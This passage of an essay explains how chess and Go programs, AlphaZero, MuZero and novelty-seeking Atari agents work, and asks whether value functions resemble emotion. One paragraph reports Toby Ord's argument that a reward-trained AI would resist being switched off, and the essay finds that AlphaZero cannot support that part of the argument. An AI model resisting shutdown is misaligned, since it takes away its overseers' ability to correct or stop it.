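Within a few years, programs were playing better than Deep Blue with far less computing power. Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken Kasparov's title in 2000, went through the 1997 games to prepare for a match of his own. He was shocked to find that the program Fritz, running on his laptop, played better than Deep Blue had.

Silver's 2014 comparison gives some idea of how this happened. In one position from game 1, Deep Blue searched 11 plies in just under three minutes. Komodo 8 searched 22 plies in about four minutes on a mid-range desktop computer, although it examined only about 5 million positions a second. The two programs count depth slightly differently, but that can't explain such a large gap. Modern engines search deeper largely by skipping or barely examining moves that look unpromising. Unlike alpha-beta, this can miss a good move, so an engine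 has to be good at choosing which moves to ignore.

Programmers also found better ways to tune evaluation functions, such as playing tens of thousands of very fast games to test each change. Silver estimated that software alone had improved by over 700 points on Elo, the chess rating scale. By the standard formula, a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score fewer than two points in 100 games, with a win counting as one point and a draw as half.

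Today's leading engines, such as Stockfish, combine search with a neural network trained to evaluate positions. Yudkowsky and Soares note that Stockfish would play worse without the network, and much worse if it could look only one move ahead. They grant that Kasparov was right about the value of an intuitive sense of a position, but he was wrong to think that a machine couldn't beat him without one.

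## AlphaGo: learned judgement in place of intuition

Deep Blue's method didn't work for Go. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory than the other. A stone can go on almost any empty point, so the first player has 361 choices. Even with perfect alpha-beta pruning, a search ten moves deep from the empty board would have to score more than 11 trillion positions, which would have taken Deep Blue about 25 hours at its average speed in the 1997 match.

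Nobody knew how to write an evaluation function for Go, so a faster computer wouldn't have been enough. Chess programmers can start by counting the pieces, but in Go the stones are all alike, players capture few of them, and a stone's worth depends on others far across the board. The economist Mitsuru Igami, in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017), points out that even professionals couldn't say what made a position good and often used phrases too vague to turn into code. Programmers came to believe that a useful evaluation function was impossible.

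Go players often explain a move by its feel, or by the "shape" the stones make. David Silver and Demis Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's announcement of the program, that people play Go "primarily through intuition and feel". Go therefore seemed a better test than chess of whether a machine could do without intuition. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014) reported in *Go-bot, go* that the best programs still could not beat top professionals. Many experts thought that would take at least another ten years, but AlphaGo did it in 2016.

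### Guessing the next move

AlphaGo's judgement came from neural networks. A neural network is in effect a formula with millions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the formula's outputs fit a set of examples.

The *policy network* assigned a probability to every legal move in a position. DeepMind trained it on nearly 30 million positions from 160,000 games between strong players on an online Go server. For each position, training adjusted the network's weights to make the human's move more probable. On positions it had not trained on, the network gave the human's move the highest probability 57 per cent of the time, compared with the previous record of 44 per cent.

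The network received the board position along with some knowledge of Go that the designers had put in by hand. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) describes an input of 48 numbers for each point on the board. Some of them gave the number of stones that a move there would capture, and others showed whether the move would work in a "ladder", a common capturing sequence.

A program that only imitated strong players was unlikely to beat the best ones, so the team copied the network and improved the copy through self-play. After a win, the procedure made every move the network had chosen in that game slightly more likely, and after a loss slightly less. This rewards some bad moves that happened to occur in won games, but good moves turn up more often in wins than in losses, so the errors tend to cancel out over many games.

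The network played against earlier versions of itself, picked at random. Igami explains that a single opponent would not have been enough, because a strategy that reliably beats one player may lose to others.

This stage lasted a day and took 1.28 million games. The improved network beat the original in 80 per cent of their games. Without searching ahead, it also won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a strong program that did search. The best previous network to play without search, which had learned only from human games, had won 11 per cent against Pachi.

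### Judging a position

The *value network* took a position and estimated the result as a number between −1 and +1. The team first trained it on complete games, but *Reinforcement Learning in Strategy-Based and Atari Games* (Shaheen, Badr and colleagues, 2025) explains that the network memorised them.

A game of Go lasts about 200 moves, so 160,000 games contain around 30 million positions but only 160,000 results. Consecutive positions in a game differ by about one stone and always have the same result. A network can do well on such data by recognising the game and memorising who won, which doesn't help with a game it hasn't seen. The team therefore had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

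The training procedure penalised the value network by the square of the gap between its estimate and the actual result, with a win counted as +1 and a loss as −1. If the player to move wins 80 per cent of the games that pass through a certain kind of position, the estimate with the lowest average penalty is the average result, +0.6. The procedure needed only a large number of positions and the results that followed, so nobody had to say what made a position good. This is how AlphaGo got the evaluation function that programmers had thought impossible.

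### Monte Carlo tree search

Go programs had begun to improve in 2006, when programmers learned to do without an evaluation function. A finished game of Go is easy to score, while a half-finished one is hard, so a program could play random moves for both sides until the board was full, see who had won, and repeat this many times. The share of wins gave a rough value for the position it started from. *Monte Carlo tree search* combines such trials, called playouts, with a growing tree of the moves the program has tried. It brought programs to the level of strong amateurs.

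AlphaGo used its networks to guide this kind of search. Each simulation had four stages:

1. **Selection:** Starting from the current position, the program follows moves through the tree it has built so far. At each turn it takes the move with the highest total of average value and bonus.
2. **Expansion:** At the edge of the tree it adds a new position, and the policy network gives each possible move from there a probability.
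3. **Evaluation:** The value network scores the new position, and the program also plays one quick game from it to the end.
4. **Backup:** The program adds the resulting score to the average of every move along the path.

The rule for selection gives each move a total of

average value + *c* × probability ÷ (1 + visits)

where the probability comes from the policy network, "visits" is the number of earlier simulations that took the move, and *c* is a multiplier that sets the size of the bonus. On the opponent's turns, the program counts values from the opponent's side. Suppose that *c* is 1 and that the program has three candidate moves. It has not tried C yet, so C's average counts as 0.

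| Move | Probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 5 | +0.10 | 0.60 ÷ 6 = 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | +0.12 | 0.30 ÷ 2 = 0.15 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 ÷ 1 = 0.10 | 0.10 |

The program selects B, although the policy network prefers A, because B has done slightly better so far and the program has barely examined it. It adds the position that follows B to the tree and evaluates it. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the method, gives the formula for this step:

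value = (1 − λ) × *v* + λ × *z*

Here *v* is the value network's estimate, *z* is the result of the quick game, and λ sets the weight of each. AlphaGo weighted them equally, with λ = 0.5. If the value network gives +0.20 and the quick game ends in a loss, the new position is worth 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.40.

B's average over two visits is now (0.12 − 0.40) ÷ 2 = −0.14. Its bonus falls to 0.30 ÷ 3 = 0.10, so its total is −0.04 and the next simulation goes to A. If A's average stayed at +0.10 and *c* stayed at 1, the program would never try C, because A's total would always be slightly higher than C's. In AlphaGo the multiplier grows slowly as the simulations add up, so the program can eventually try a neglected move. When time runs out, the program plays the move it has visited most.

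A separate, much cruder policy chose the moves in the quick games. It matched the human move only 24 per cent of the time, but it chose a move in two millionths of a second, 1,500 times as fast as the policy network. The two halves of the evaluation have different weaknesses. The value network can misjudge a position unlike those it was trained on, while a quick game reaches a definite result, but through poor moves.

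To guide the search, the team used the original policy network, trained only on human games, even though the improved network beat it four times out of five. The probable reason, according to Shaheen and colleagues, is that people consider a range of promising moves, whereas self-play had trained the improved network to concentrate on a single move. A search needs alternatives to compare. Plaat still finds the choice surprising and thinks nobody fully understands it.

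The bonus is a working example of the substitute for curiosity that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. It directs effort towards moves that look promising but that the program has explored little, and it shrinks as the program explores them more. It doesn't quite match their description, though, because the program never calculates the value of the extra information. The bonus is a rule of thumb whose strength the designers chose.

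The policy network also narrows the options before the slower reasoning starts, a role Damasio gave to somatic markers. It favors moves that strong players made in similar positions, so, unlike alpha-beta pruning, it can steer the program away from a good move. If it gives that move a low enough probability, the search may run out of time before trying it.

### The matches

AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, roughly 2,000 times fewer than Deep Blue's average. On a single machine with 48 processor cores and 8 graphics chips, it won all but one of about 500 games against the best other Go programs. Even after giving three of them four free moves at the start, it won 77 per cent of its games against Crazy Stone, 86 per cent against Zen and 99 per cent against Pachi. A version that ran on many machines, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, was even stronger.

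In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in London. It was the first program to beat a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. Fan had expected to win. After losing the first game he changed his strategy and fought more, but he lost the other four games too. In Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, he said that people make big mistakes because they get tired or want too much to win, but of the program he said: "It's very strong and stable, it seems like a wall." He added that if nobody had told him it was a computer, he might have taken it for a strong and slightly strange human player.

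The referee, Toby Manning, also noticed how calmly AlphaGo played. It tended not to start fights where a person might have. When he looked through the games afterwards, he thought you couldn't tell which player was the computer, and only its use of time struck him as not human.

Fan's remark resembles Kasparov's complaint that Deep Blue was undisturbed by anything around it. Both men described an opponent that pressure could not affect, and both had just lost, so their accounts are better evidence of what the matches were like for them than of why they lost. AlphaGo's calm style need not come from a lack of emotion. A program without anger can still attack recklessly, and training a program only to win does not reward a large win more than a small, safe one.

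Fan was well below the best players in the world, and some experts doubted that AlphaGo was ready for them. Jonathan Schaeffer compared it to a child prodigy without much experience and said he would bet on the human in its next match. AlphaGo played that match in Seoul in March 2016 against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. By then the team had improved the networks and the search, and the program ran on 48 of Google's specialised chips for neural networks. In DeepMind's tests, the new version gave the old one a head start of three or four stones and still won more than half the time.

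AlphaGo beat Lee 4–1, losing only the fourth game. Its move 37 in the second game astonished professionals. A later version beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, 3–0 in May 2017.

### What "intuition" refers to

The results leave open whether AlphaGo won by intuition or by calculation. DeepMind's team tested versions with some of the networks switched off, and every version was weaker than the full system. Plaat concludes that the policy network, the value network and the crude policy for quick games all contributed significantly and complemented one another.

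Search and learned judgement were also each far weaker without the other. The improved policy network played like a good amateur when it chose moves without search. Earlier programs that searched without such networks had also reached strong amateur level, and AlphaGo beat them almost every time. In AlphaGo Zero, its successor, search still added about 2,000 Elo points to the network's rating. By the standard formula, a player rated that far below an opponent can expect to score about one point in 100,000 games.

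*AlphaGomoku* (2018), a paper on a similar program for the simpler game of gomoku, compares the network to intuition and the search to contemplation. On this view, intuition proposes moves and estimates how good they are, but the search makes the final decision. The comparison is reasonable as long as the words aren't taken too literally. Silver and Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo plays out the rest of the game "in its imagination", which is an example of the wishful naming that Mitchell warned about, because the program was running simulated games.

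"Intuition" can mean a quick judgement that a person has learned from experience and can't explain. The policy network mostly fits this description. It returns its probabilities in three thousandths of a second without working through any line of play, and nobody can tell the reasons for a move by looking at its 4.6 million weights. Dennett described Kasparov's intuition in much the same way.

Intuition can also mean a felt pull towards one move or away from another, which is the sense that matters to Damasio. AlphaGo has no body, and so nothing like a racing pulse or a sinking stomach. When professionals spoke of feel, they may have meant a bodily signal, learned pattern recognition, or a mixture they couldn't separate. AlphaGo doesn't settle which, but it does show that learned pattern recognition, combined with search, is enough to beat them. The people who thought a machine would need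 human feelings to judge a Go position were therefore wrong.

AlphaGo may still have benefited from human emotion indirectly. The network that guided its search had learned from 160,000 games between people, so if emotion helped those players choose their moves, the network gained that benefit by copying them. This objection applies less to the value network, which learned from self-play, although the program that played those games had also started by imitating people. AlphaGo went on to beat the best human players, so its judgement can't have come entirely from imitation. It is hard to tell how much did while the training data includes human games, and DeepMind removed them for AlphaGo Zero.

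## AlphaZero and MuZero: learning from wins and losses alone

AlphaGo Zero learned Go without studying any human games. DeepMind gave it the rules and the positions of the stones, and it began by playing at random. Human emotion may have shaped the games used to train the original AlphaGo, but it couldn't have influenced AlphaGo Zero that way.

Mastering Go takes a person years of practice, and ambition, pride and fear of losing help keep them at it. AlphaGo Zero had none of these motives, so it needed something else to make it practise, as well as a way to turn that practice into better play.

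### The self-play loop

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network instead of AlphaGo's separate policy and value networks. The network takes a position and returns both a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program trains it:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network.
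2. The search gives each move a probability that depends on how often the simulations visited it, and the program picks its move using those probabilities.
3. At the end of the game, the rules settle who won. The program labels every position +1 if the player to move went on to win, and −1 if that player lost.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's, and its estimates come closer to the labels.
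5. The adjusted network guides the search in the next games.

The loop works because the search usually chooses better moves than the network does alone. Training the network to match the search's choices lets it find some of those moves without searching, and the next search then starts from better guesses. Training also needs the final results of the games, because without them the network and the search could converge on moves that lose.

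The *loss* is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. For one position it is

loss = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared gap between the actual result *z* and the network's estimate *v*. In the second, **π** is the list of move probabilities from the search and **p** is the list from the network. The program multiplies each search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability for the same move and adds up the products. These logarithms are never positive, so the minus sign makes the term a penalty, which is smallest when the two lists match. The last term is the sum of the squares of all the network's weights (θ), multiplied by a small constant *c*. It discourages extreme weights, which helps stop the network from memorising its training games.

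Suppose a position has three legal moves and the player to move goes on to win, so *z* = +1. The search visited the moves 320, 1,120 and 160 times, which gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Suppose also that the weight penalty is 0.05.

| | Before training | After some training |
|---|---|---|
| Network's move probabilities | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.15 |
| Network's estimate of the result | +0.2 | +0.3 |
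| Squared error | (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 | (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 |
| Mismatch with the search | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| Weight penalty | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss | 1.83 | 1.47 |

The mismatch before training is −(0.2 × log 0.50 + 0.7 × log 0.30 + 0.1 × log 0.20) = 1.14, using natural logarithms. A perfect match would give 0.80, the lowest possible value here. The search preferred the second move, which the network had underrated, so training raises that move's probability.

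### Practice without ambition

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for about three days and played 4.9 million games against itself. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000. After 36 hours, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in Seoul after several months of training. After 72 hours, it played AlphaGo Lee under the same conditions as the Seoul match and won 100–0. It used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

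A second version with a larger network trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Master used a similar method but had also learned from human games. It had won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of strong human players. It predicted those moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and at first also played better, but AlphaGo Zero was the stronger player within a day. Human examples helped early in training, but a program that could practise this much did not need them.

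AlphaGo Zero's persistence came from outside the network. A training program started another game whenever one finished, and engineers decided how long it should run. A child learning Go needs motivation to choose practice over something more pleasant, but AlphaGo Zero never had to make that choice. Its results therefore don't show how a machine would keep working at a goal if it had to decide for itself what to do next.

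In self-play one side always loses, so AlphaGo Zero lost as many training games as it won. Its loss function penalizes the gap between the network's estimate and the result, and doesn't treat defeat as especially bad. If the network estimates +0.2, a win produces a squared error of (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and a defeat produces (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, but at an estimate of −0.2 the figures are reversed. An unexpected win therefore changes the network as much as an equally unexpected defeat. Once training ends the weights stay fixed, so a defeat has no effect on the next game. By contrast, the healthy participants in Shiv and colleagues' betting game became more cautious after losing a coin toss, even though the tosses were independent.

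The philosopher Toby Ord draws on AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, to argue that advanced AI could be an existential risk. In *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (Nautilus, 2020), he says that a sufficiently intelligent system trained on reward would resist being switched off because it would collect less reward, not out of fear, resentment or a will to live. AlphaZero supports part of this argument, since training on results alone produced a system that pursued only winning and did so very effectively. It can't support the claim about resisting shutdown, because its search covers only board positions, which don't include being switched off.

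### The match with Stockfish

AlphaZero applied almost the same loop to chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It counted a draw as 0 and updated one network continually, whereas AlphaGo Zero had replaced its best player only when a new one beat it by a clear margin. DeepMind trained a separate copy for each game, which took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go.

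*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, December 2017) reported that AlphaZero had played 100 games against Stockfish, then the computer chess champion. AlphaZero won 28, drew 72 and lost none.

Several grandmasters were astonished, but others doubted that the match was fair, the journalist Peter Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess*. Hikaru Nakamura said that AlphaZero was in effect using a Google supercomputer while Stockfish ran on something like his laptop. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that both programs had exactly one minute for every move, although Stockfish's developers had put a lot of work into choosing when to spend longer on a move. He also said that the version of Stockfish was a year old and that its hash table, which stores positions it has already examined, was much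 too small at one gigabyte. He expected a much higher share of draws under normal conditions.

DeepMind answered most of these complaints a year later in its final paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Each program had three hours a game plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in the championship. Its hash table was now 32 gigabytes, according to Albert Silver's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* (2018). Over 1,000 games, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew 839. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong book of opening moves.

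Romstad was right about the draws, which rose from 72 to 84 per cent. AlphaZero's share of the points fell from 64 per cent to about 57, which cuts its lead from 100 rating points to about 50 by the standard formula. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, but the first match had exaggerated the margin.

The complaint about hardware applies more to AlphaZero's training than to the match. During the match, AlphaZero ran on four chips, each roughly as fast as a high-end graphics card. In training, it passed Stockfish after four hours, but 5,000 chips were generating its practice games, and a single chip would have needed over two years to do the same work. Romstad called the four-hour figure "highly misleading" for this reason.

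AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, and Stockfish about 60 million. AlphaZero still won when it had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. Stockfish came out ahead only when it had thirty times as long as AlphaZero, Chess.com reported in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*. AlphaZero made up for calculating much less by choosing better which moves to examine. It still calculated far more than people do. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, told reporters that a grandmaster probably looks at about 100 positions per decision, according to VentureBeat.

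Kasparov, commenting on the final paper, was pleased that AlphaZero had an open, dynamic style like his own, and thought many of the positions it chose looked "risky and aggressive". The referee of AlphaGo's match with Fan Hui had been struck by how calmly that program played. The two programs are closely related and neither has emotions, yet one looked daring and the other calm, so a program's style is a poor guide to what is going on inside it.

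### MuZero: planning without the rules

AlphaZero still needed the rules of the game. Whenever its search tried a move, an exact simulator worked out the resulting position. Few problems outside games come with such a simulator. MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, learns its own substitute. It has three parts, each a neural network:

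- **The representation function** turns what the program has observed, such as recent board positions or video-game screens, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
- **The dynamics function** takes a hidden state and a possible action. It returns a predicted reward and the next hidden state.
- **The prediction function** takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position.

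To plan, MuZero applies the representation function once, to the current situation. It then runs a tree search in which the dynamics function takes the place of the rules. Suppose MuZero considers two actions in a video game, and that the dynamics function predicts no points for the first and 10 for the second. The prediction function then gives the state after them a value of 50. MuZero discounts later points slightly, by a factor of 0.997 for each step, so this line is worth

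0 + 0.997 × 10 + 0.997² × 50 ≈ 59.7

The search compares this with the totals for other lines of play.

During training, MuZero takes a sequence of actions from a game it has played and runs its model through the same actions for five steps. Training then adjusts the model so that its predictions of the rewards, the search's choices and the later results are closer to what happened. The model's hidden state only has to help make these predictions, so it doesn't have to look like a chessboard or contain enough information to redraw one.

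MuZero learns "without the rules" only in a limited sense. In board games, it receives a list of the legal moves in the current position and, when the game ends, the result. Its search doesn't have this information, so it can consider illegal moves or continue past checkmate, but MuZero soon learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in real games.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained it on 57 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, using the same method and a fresh copy for each game. Researchers compare Atari results on a scale where random play counts as 0 per cent and a human tester's score as 100 per cent:

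normalised score = (program − random) ÷ (human − random)

In Ms. Pac-Man, random play scored 307, the human 6,952 and MuZero 243,401, which is 3,658 per cent on a scale where random play is 0 and the human is 100. MuZero's median across the 57 games was 2,041 per cent, a record at the time, and it beat the previous best program in 42 of them. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of continuous play.

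### A game with almost no rewards

MuZero beat the human score in 51 of the 57 games. It did very badly in the other six. In Montezuma's Revenge, it averaged 0 points, while the human scored 4,753.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a pyramid of underground rooms. To earn the first points, the player must climb down a ladder, jump to a pole and then to a platform, go down another ladder, jump over an enemy, climb a third ladder and take a key. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) notes that DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, also scored 0 after 200 million frames. If reaching the key took only 20 decisions, a random player with a one-in-three chance of getting each one right would succeed about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

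MuZero failed because of how it learns. It never reached the key, so every reward it received was zero. Its model learned to predict zero and was always correct, which left the value function with no errors to learn from and the search with no basis for choosing one line of play over another. Like AlphaGo's, MuZero's tree search includes a bonus for neglected moves, but the bonus only directs the search within the model and doesn't send the program to parts of the game it has never seen.

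A program that plays a board game against itself doesn't face the problem of rare rewards. Even if two players place stones at random, a game of Go ends and one of them wins, so the first day of practice produces results to learn from. AlphaZero could therefore learn without anything like curiosity about its surroundings. Its success is weak evidence about whether a learner needs curiosity when rewards are rare.

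### Paying a program for novelty

One remedy is to reward the program for reaching unfamiliar situations. Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues (2020), in *Never Give Up*, add a bonus to the points from the game:

total reward = game reward + β × novelty bonus

Here β sets how much novelty counts. The bonus has two parts. The first compares the current situation with everything the program has met since the current game began. If the program has been in *n* similar situations, this part is roughly 1 ÷ √*n*, so it is about 1 after one similar situation, 0.5 after four and 0.1 after a hundred. It resets with each new game, so the program again earns a bonus for going through familiar rooms on the way to whatever lies beyond them.

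The second part measures how unfamiliar a screen is relative to the program's whole training. A network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict that list. It predicts badly for screens unlike those it has trained on, so a large error indicates an unfamiliar screen. The program converts the error into a multiplier between 1 and 5. With β = 0.3, the program earns 0.3 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.3 for a fourth visit to a situation with a multiplier of 2.

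A simple bonus of this kind can reward a program for watching things change. Someone standing still on a busy street, for example, sees endless new scenes as cars and pedestrians pass. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore trained another network to infer from two successive screens which action the program took between them. Details the program can't affect don't help with that task, so they have little effect on the bonus.

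Never Give Up averaged 8,400 points in Pitfall!, another Atari game with very rare rewards. No earlier program had scored in it without human demonstrations or hand-made features. But seeking novelty can also lower a program's score. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) includes a test on a simple game in which a program searches an empty room for a coin, and finding the coin ends the game. The program collects the most novelty by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square, which earns nothing in the game itself.

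Agent57 is an improved version of Never Give Up. It estimates game rewards and novelty bonuses with separate networks, and it learns 32 policies, from one that ignores novelty to one that seeks it strongly. At the start of each game it picks a policy, favouring those that have recently scored well but still trying others. It was the first program to beat the human benchmark in all 57 games, and it scored 9,352 in Montezuma's Revenge. But it learned slowly, taking 78 billion frames, about 41 years of play, to pass the human score in Skiing. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) describes a successor that learned far more quickly. In Alien, the successor scored about 41,000 after 200 million frames, compared with about 3,100 for Agent57 after a billion.

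### Returning to promising places

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) argues that novelty bonuses left two problems unsolved. A program may lose the ability to return to a promising place. If it keeps taking random actions on the way there, it may also never arrive, especially when one mistake is fatal.

Go-Explore keeps an archive of the places it has reached and the best route to each. It groups similar screens by shrinking them to coarse pictures. It picks a place from the archive, returns there, explores with random actions and adds anything new. In the main Atari experiments, it returned by restoring a saved copy of the game. A second stage of training used the best routes as demonstrations, so that the final program could cope when the game sometimes repeated an action unexpectedly.

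| Player | Average score in Montezuma's Revenge |
|---|---|
| MuZero | 0 |
| Human benchmark | 4,753 |
| Agent57 | 9,352 |
| Go-Explore | 43,791 |
| Go-Explore with added knowledge of the game | 1,731,645 |

The added knowledge was the player's room and position, the level and the keys collected. With it, Go-Explore beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Agent57 was tested without the randomly repeated actions, so its score isn't strictly comparable with Go-Explore's. Ecoffet and colleagues made a more direct comparison using a simulated robot arm that earned a reward only for putting an object on the right shelf. A program with a novelty bonus never earned the reward in a billion frames, while Go-Explore succeeded in a fiftieth as many.

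Saved copies gave Go-Explore an advantage that doesn't exist in real life. Ecoffet and colleagues also built a version that learned to return to a place through its own actions, which is closer to what a person or real robot would have to do. Researchers still use Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration. *TopoExplore* (2026), for instance, compares a new method with Go-Explore when both have the same knowledge of the game.

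### Is a novelty bonus curiosity?

Researchers often call this approach "curiosity-driven exploration". The name has some justification, even if it is an obvious candidate for Mitchell's list of wishful mnemonics. The bonus responds to unfamiliar things, fades as they become familiar, and changes both what the program does and what it learns. Never Give Up also receives its latest bonus as an input, so recent novelty can directly affect its next action. By the functional definition of emotion, this comes fairly close to a simple form of curiosity, though nothing about it suggests that the program feels interested.

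The resemblance is limited even in function. A curious person often wants the answer to a particular question and may keep pursuing it long after the subject has stopped being new, while the bonus measures only how different a situation is from earlier ones. The designers also decided what counts as different, and they can remove the bonus's effect by choosing the policy with β set to zero.

These programs also complicate Yudkowsky and Soares's account of curiosity, in which a machine can explore because its records show that exploring leads to rewards. A program in Montezuma's Revenge has explored thousands of times and found nothing, so its records suggest that exploring is worthless. A reasoner with broader knowledge could do better, since anyone who has played other video games expects a key to open something, but MuZero had no such knowledge. Never Give Up addressed this by making novelty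 rewarding in itself, which is closer to human curiosity than to a calculation of what the information is worth.

Agent57 does both. Its policies seek novelty for its own sake, but it chooses among them by how many points each has scored. Engineers call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a row of slot machines. Yudkowsky and Soares used almost the same example, a row of levers, to explain how a machine could do without boredom.

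Go-Explore shows that a novelty reward isn't the only solution. It explored by random action and used its memory to return to promising places, although it too favoured places it had visited less often. When rewards are rare, a program seems to need some way of seeking out the unfamiliar before doing so has earned any reward. This modestly supports the suggestion in *From cacophony to hierarchy* that different designs may converge on functional analogues of emotions, at least for curiosity. However, the analogues can work quite differently from one another, and these programs needed them only because the score gave them so little guidance.

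## Whether a value estimate counts as an emotion

The argument from Deep Blue holds only if a program with a value function has no emotion. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has suggested that emotion may work much like a value function. If it does, AlphaGo's value network was a simple emotion, and AlphaGo's victories don't show that a machine can win without emotion.

Sutskever made the suggestion in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He recalled reading about a man who had lost all emotion after a stroke or an accident. The man was articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. He sounds a lot like Elliot, except for the socks and the cause of the damage.

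Patel asked what the equivalent of emotion would be in machine learning. "It should be some kind of a value function thing," Sutskever said. He gave the example of a chess player who loses a piece and knows before the game ends that something has gone wrong. AI models that train on long problems often get a score only for the finished solution, after thousands of steps. A value function could signal much earlier that an approach was failing. Sutskever thinks a teenager learning to drive has something similar, a sense of how badly the drive is going that doesn't depend on a teacher.

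He also made a slightly different suggestion, that emotions modulate the human value function in some way that evolution has hard-coded. Fear, for example, might make a risky option look worse. On this view, AlphaGo had a value function but no emotion, whereas it did have an emotion if emotion is itself a value function.

Sutskever conceded that a system could learn the same things without a value function, "just more slowly". AlphaGo's training partly supports this, because its policy network improved through self-play without a value function.

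Without a value function, a program may never finish working out which move to choose. With five plausible moves a turn, there are about 8 × 10⁵⁵ ways to play the next 80 moves. Earlier Go programs used random playouts instead and reached only strong amateur level, but they also lacked AlphaGo's policy network, so the missing value function doesn't fully explain their weaker play.

### Prediction errors

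A value function estimates how well things stand. Several theories of emotion start instead from the *prediction error*, which measures how much better or worse things have just become than the estimate implied:

prediction error = reward + γ × next value − current value

Here γ is the discount on later rewards, which was 0.997 for MuZero's video games. A board game doesn't need one, so γ can be 1. Suppose that a position's value is the player's chance of winning, that a win brings a reward of 1, and that an oversight cuts the player's chances from 0.60 to 0.35. There is no reward yet, so the error is

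0 + 1 × 0.35 − 0.60 = −0.25

A learning program would use this error to lower its estimate of the earlier position. If it corrects a tenth of the error each time, the estimate falls from 0.60 to 0.575. If the opponent then blunders and the player wins at once, the next error is 1 + 0 − 0.35 = +0.65. The two errors add up to +0.40, the difference between the win's value of 1 and the original estimate of 0.60.

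Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, propose that this error is the agent's happiness, leaving aside whether the agent is conscious. They reject the simpler idea that happiness is reward. If it were, adding the same amount to every reward would make the agent happier at every step without changing which actions were best. In another of their examples, an airline passenger receives a free drink just as the crew announces that the engines have failed. The drink is a reward, but the passenger now expects a much worse future.

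Under Daswani and Leike's definition, an agent that knows its world perfectly has an average happiness of zero. A player who correctly estimates a 0.60 chance of winning has a happiness of +0.40 after a win and −0.60 after a loss, and 0.6 × 0.40 − 0.4 × 0.60 = 0. A champion would therefore be no happier on average than a weak player, as long as both had accurate expectations. Daswani and Leike tested their definition on data from a smartphone gambling game with 18,420 players. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.56 with the happiness that players reported, and adding up the players' rewards did about as well, at 0.59. They called the result inconclusive.

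*A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion* (Broekens, 2018) treats joy and distress as prediction errors, and hope and fear as anticipated errors. Broekens gives the example of his six-year-old son looking into a ravine while the boy's mother holds on to him. She is afraid because she imagines him falling, which produces a large negative error. The boy doesn't imagine falling and isn't afraid.

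Look-ahead search does something similar when it follows a line into a position much worse than the program had estimated. But Broekens also defines emotions as experiences grounded in bodily sensations, which rules out a chess program even though his formula would fit one.

### Dopamine and mood

The brain appears to use a similar signal. In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded monkeys' neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in learning and motivation. The neurons fired in a burst when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light or sound came before the juice, they fired at that signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the expected juice didn't arrive, they fired less at the moment it was due. The formula gives the same pattern. For juice worth 1, the error is +1 when the juice is a surprise, 0 when the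 monkey fully expects it and −1 when it fails to come.

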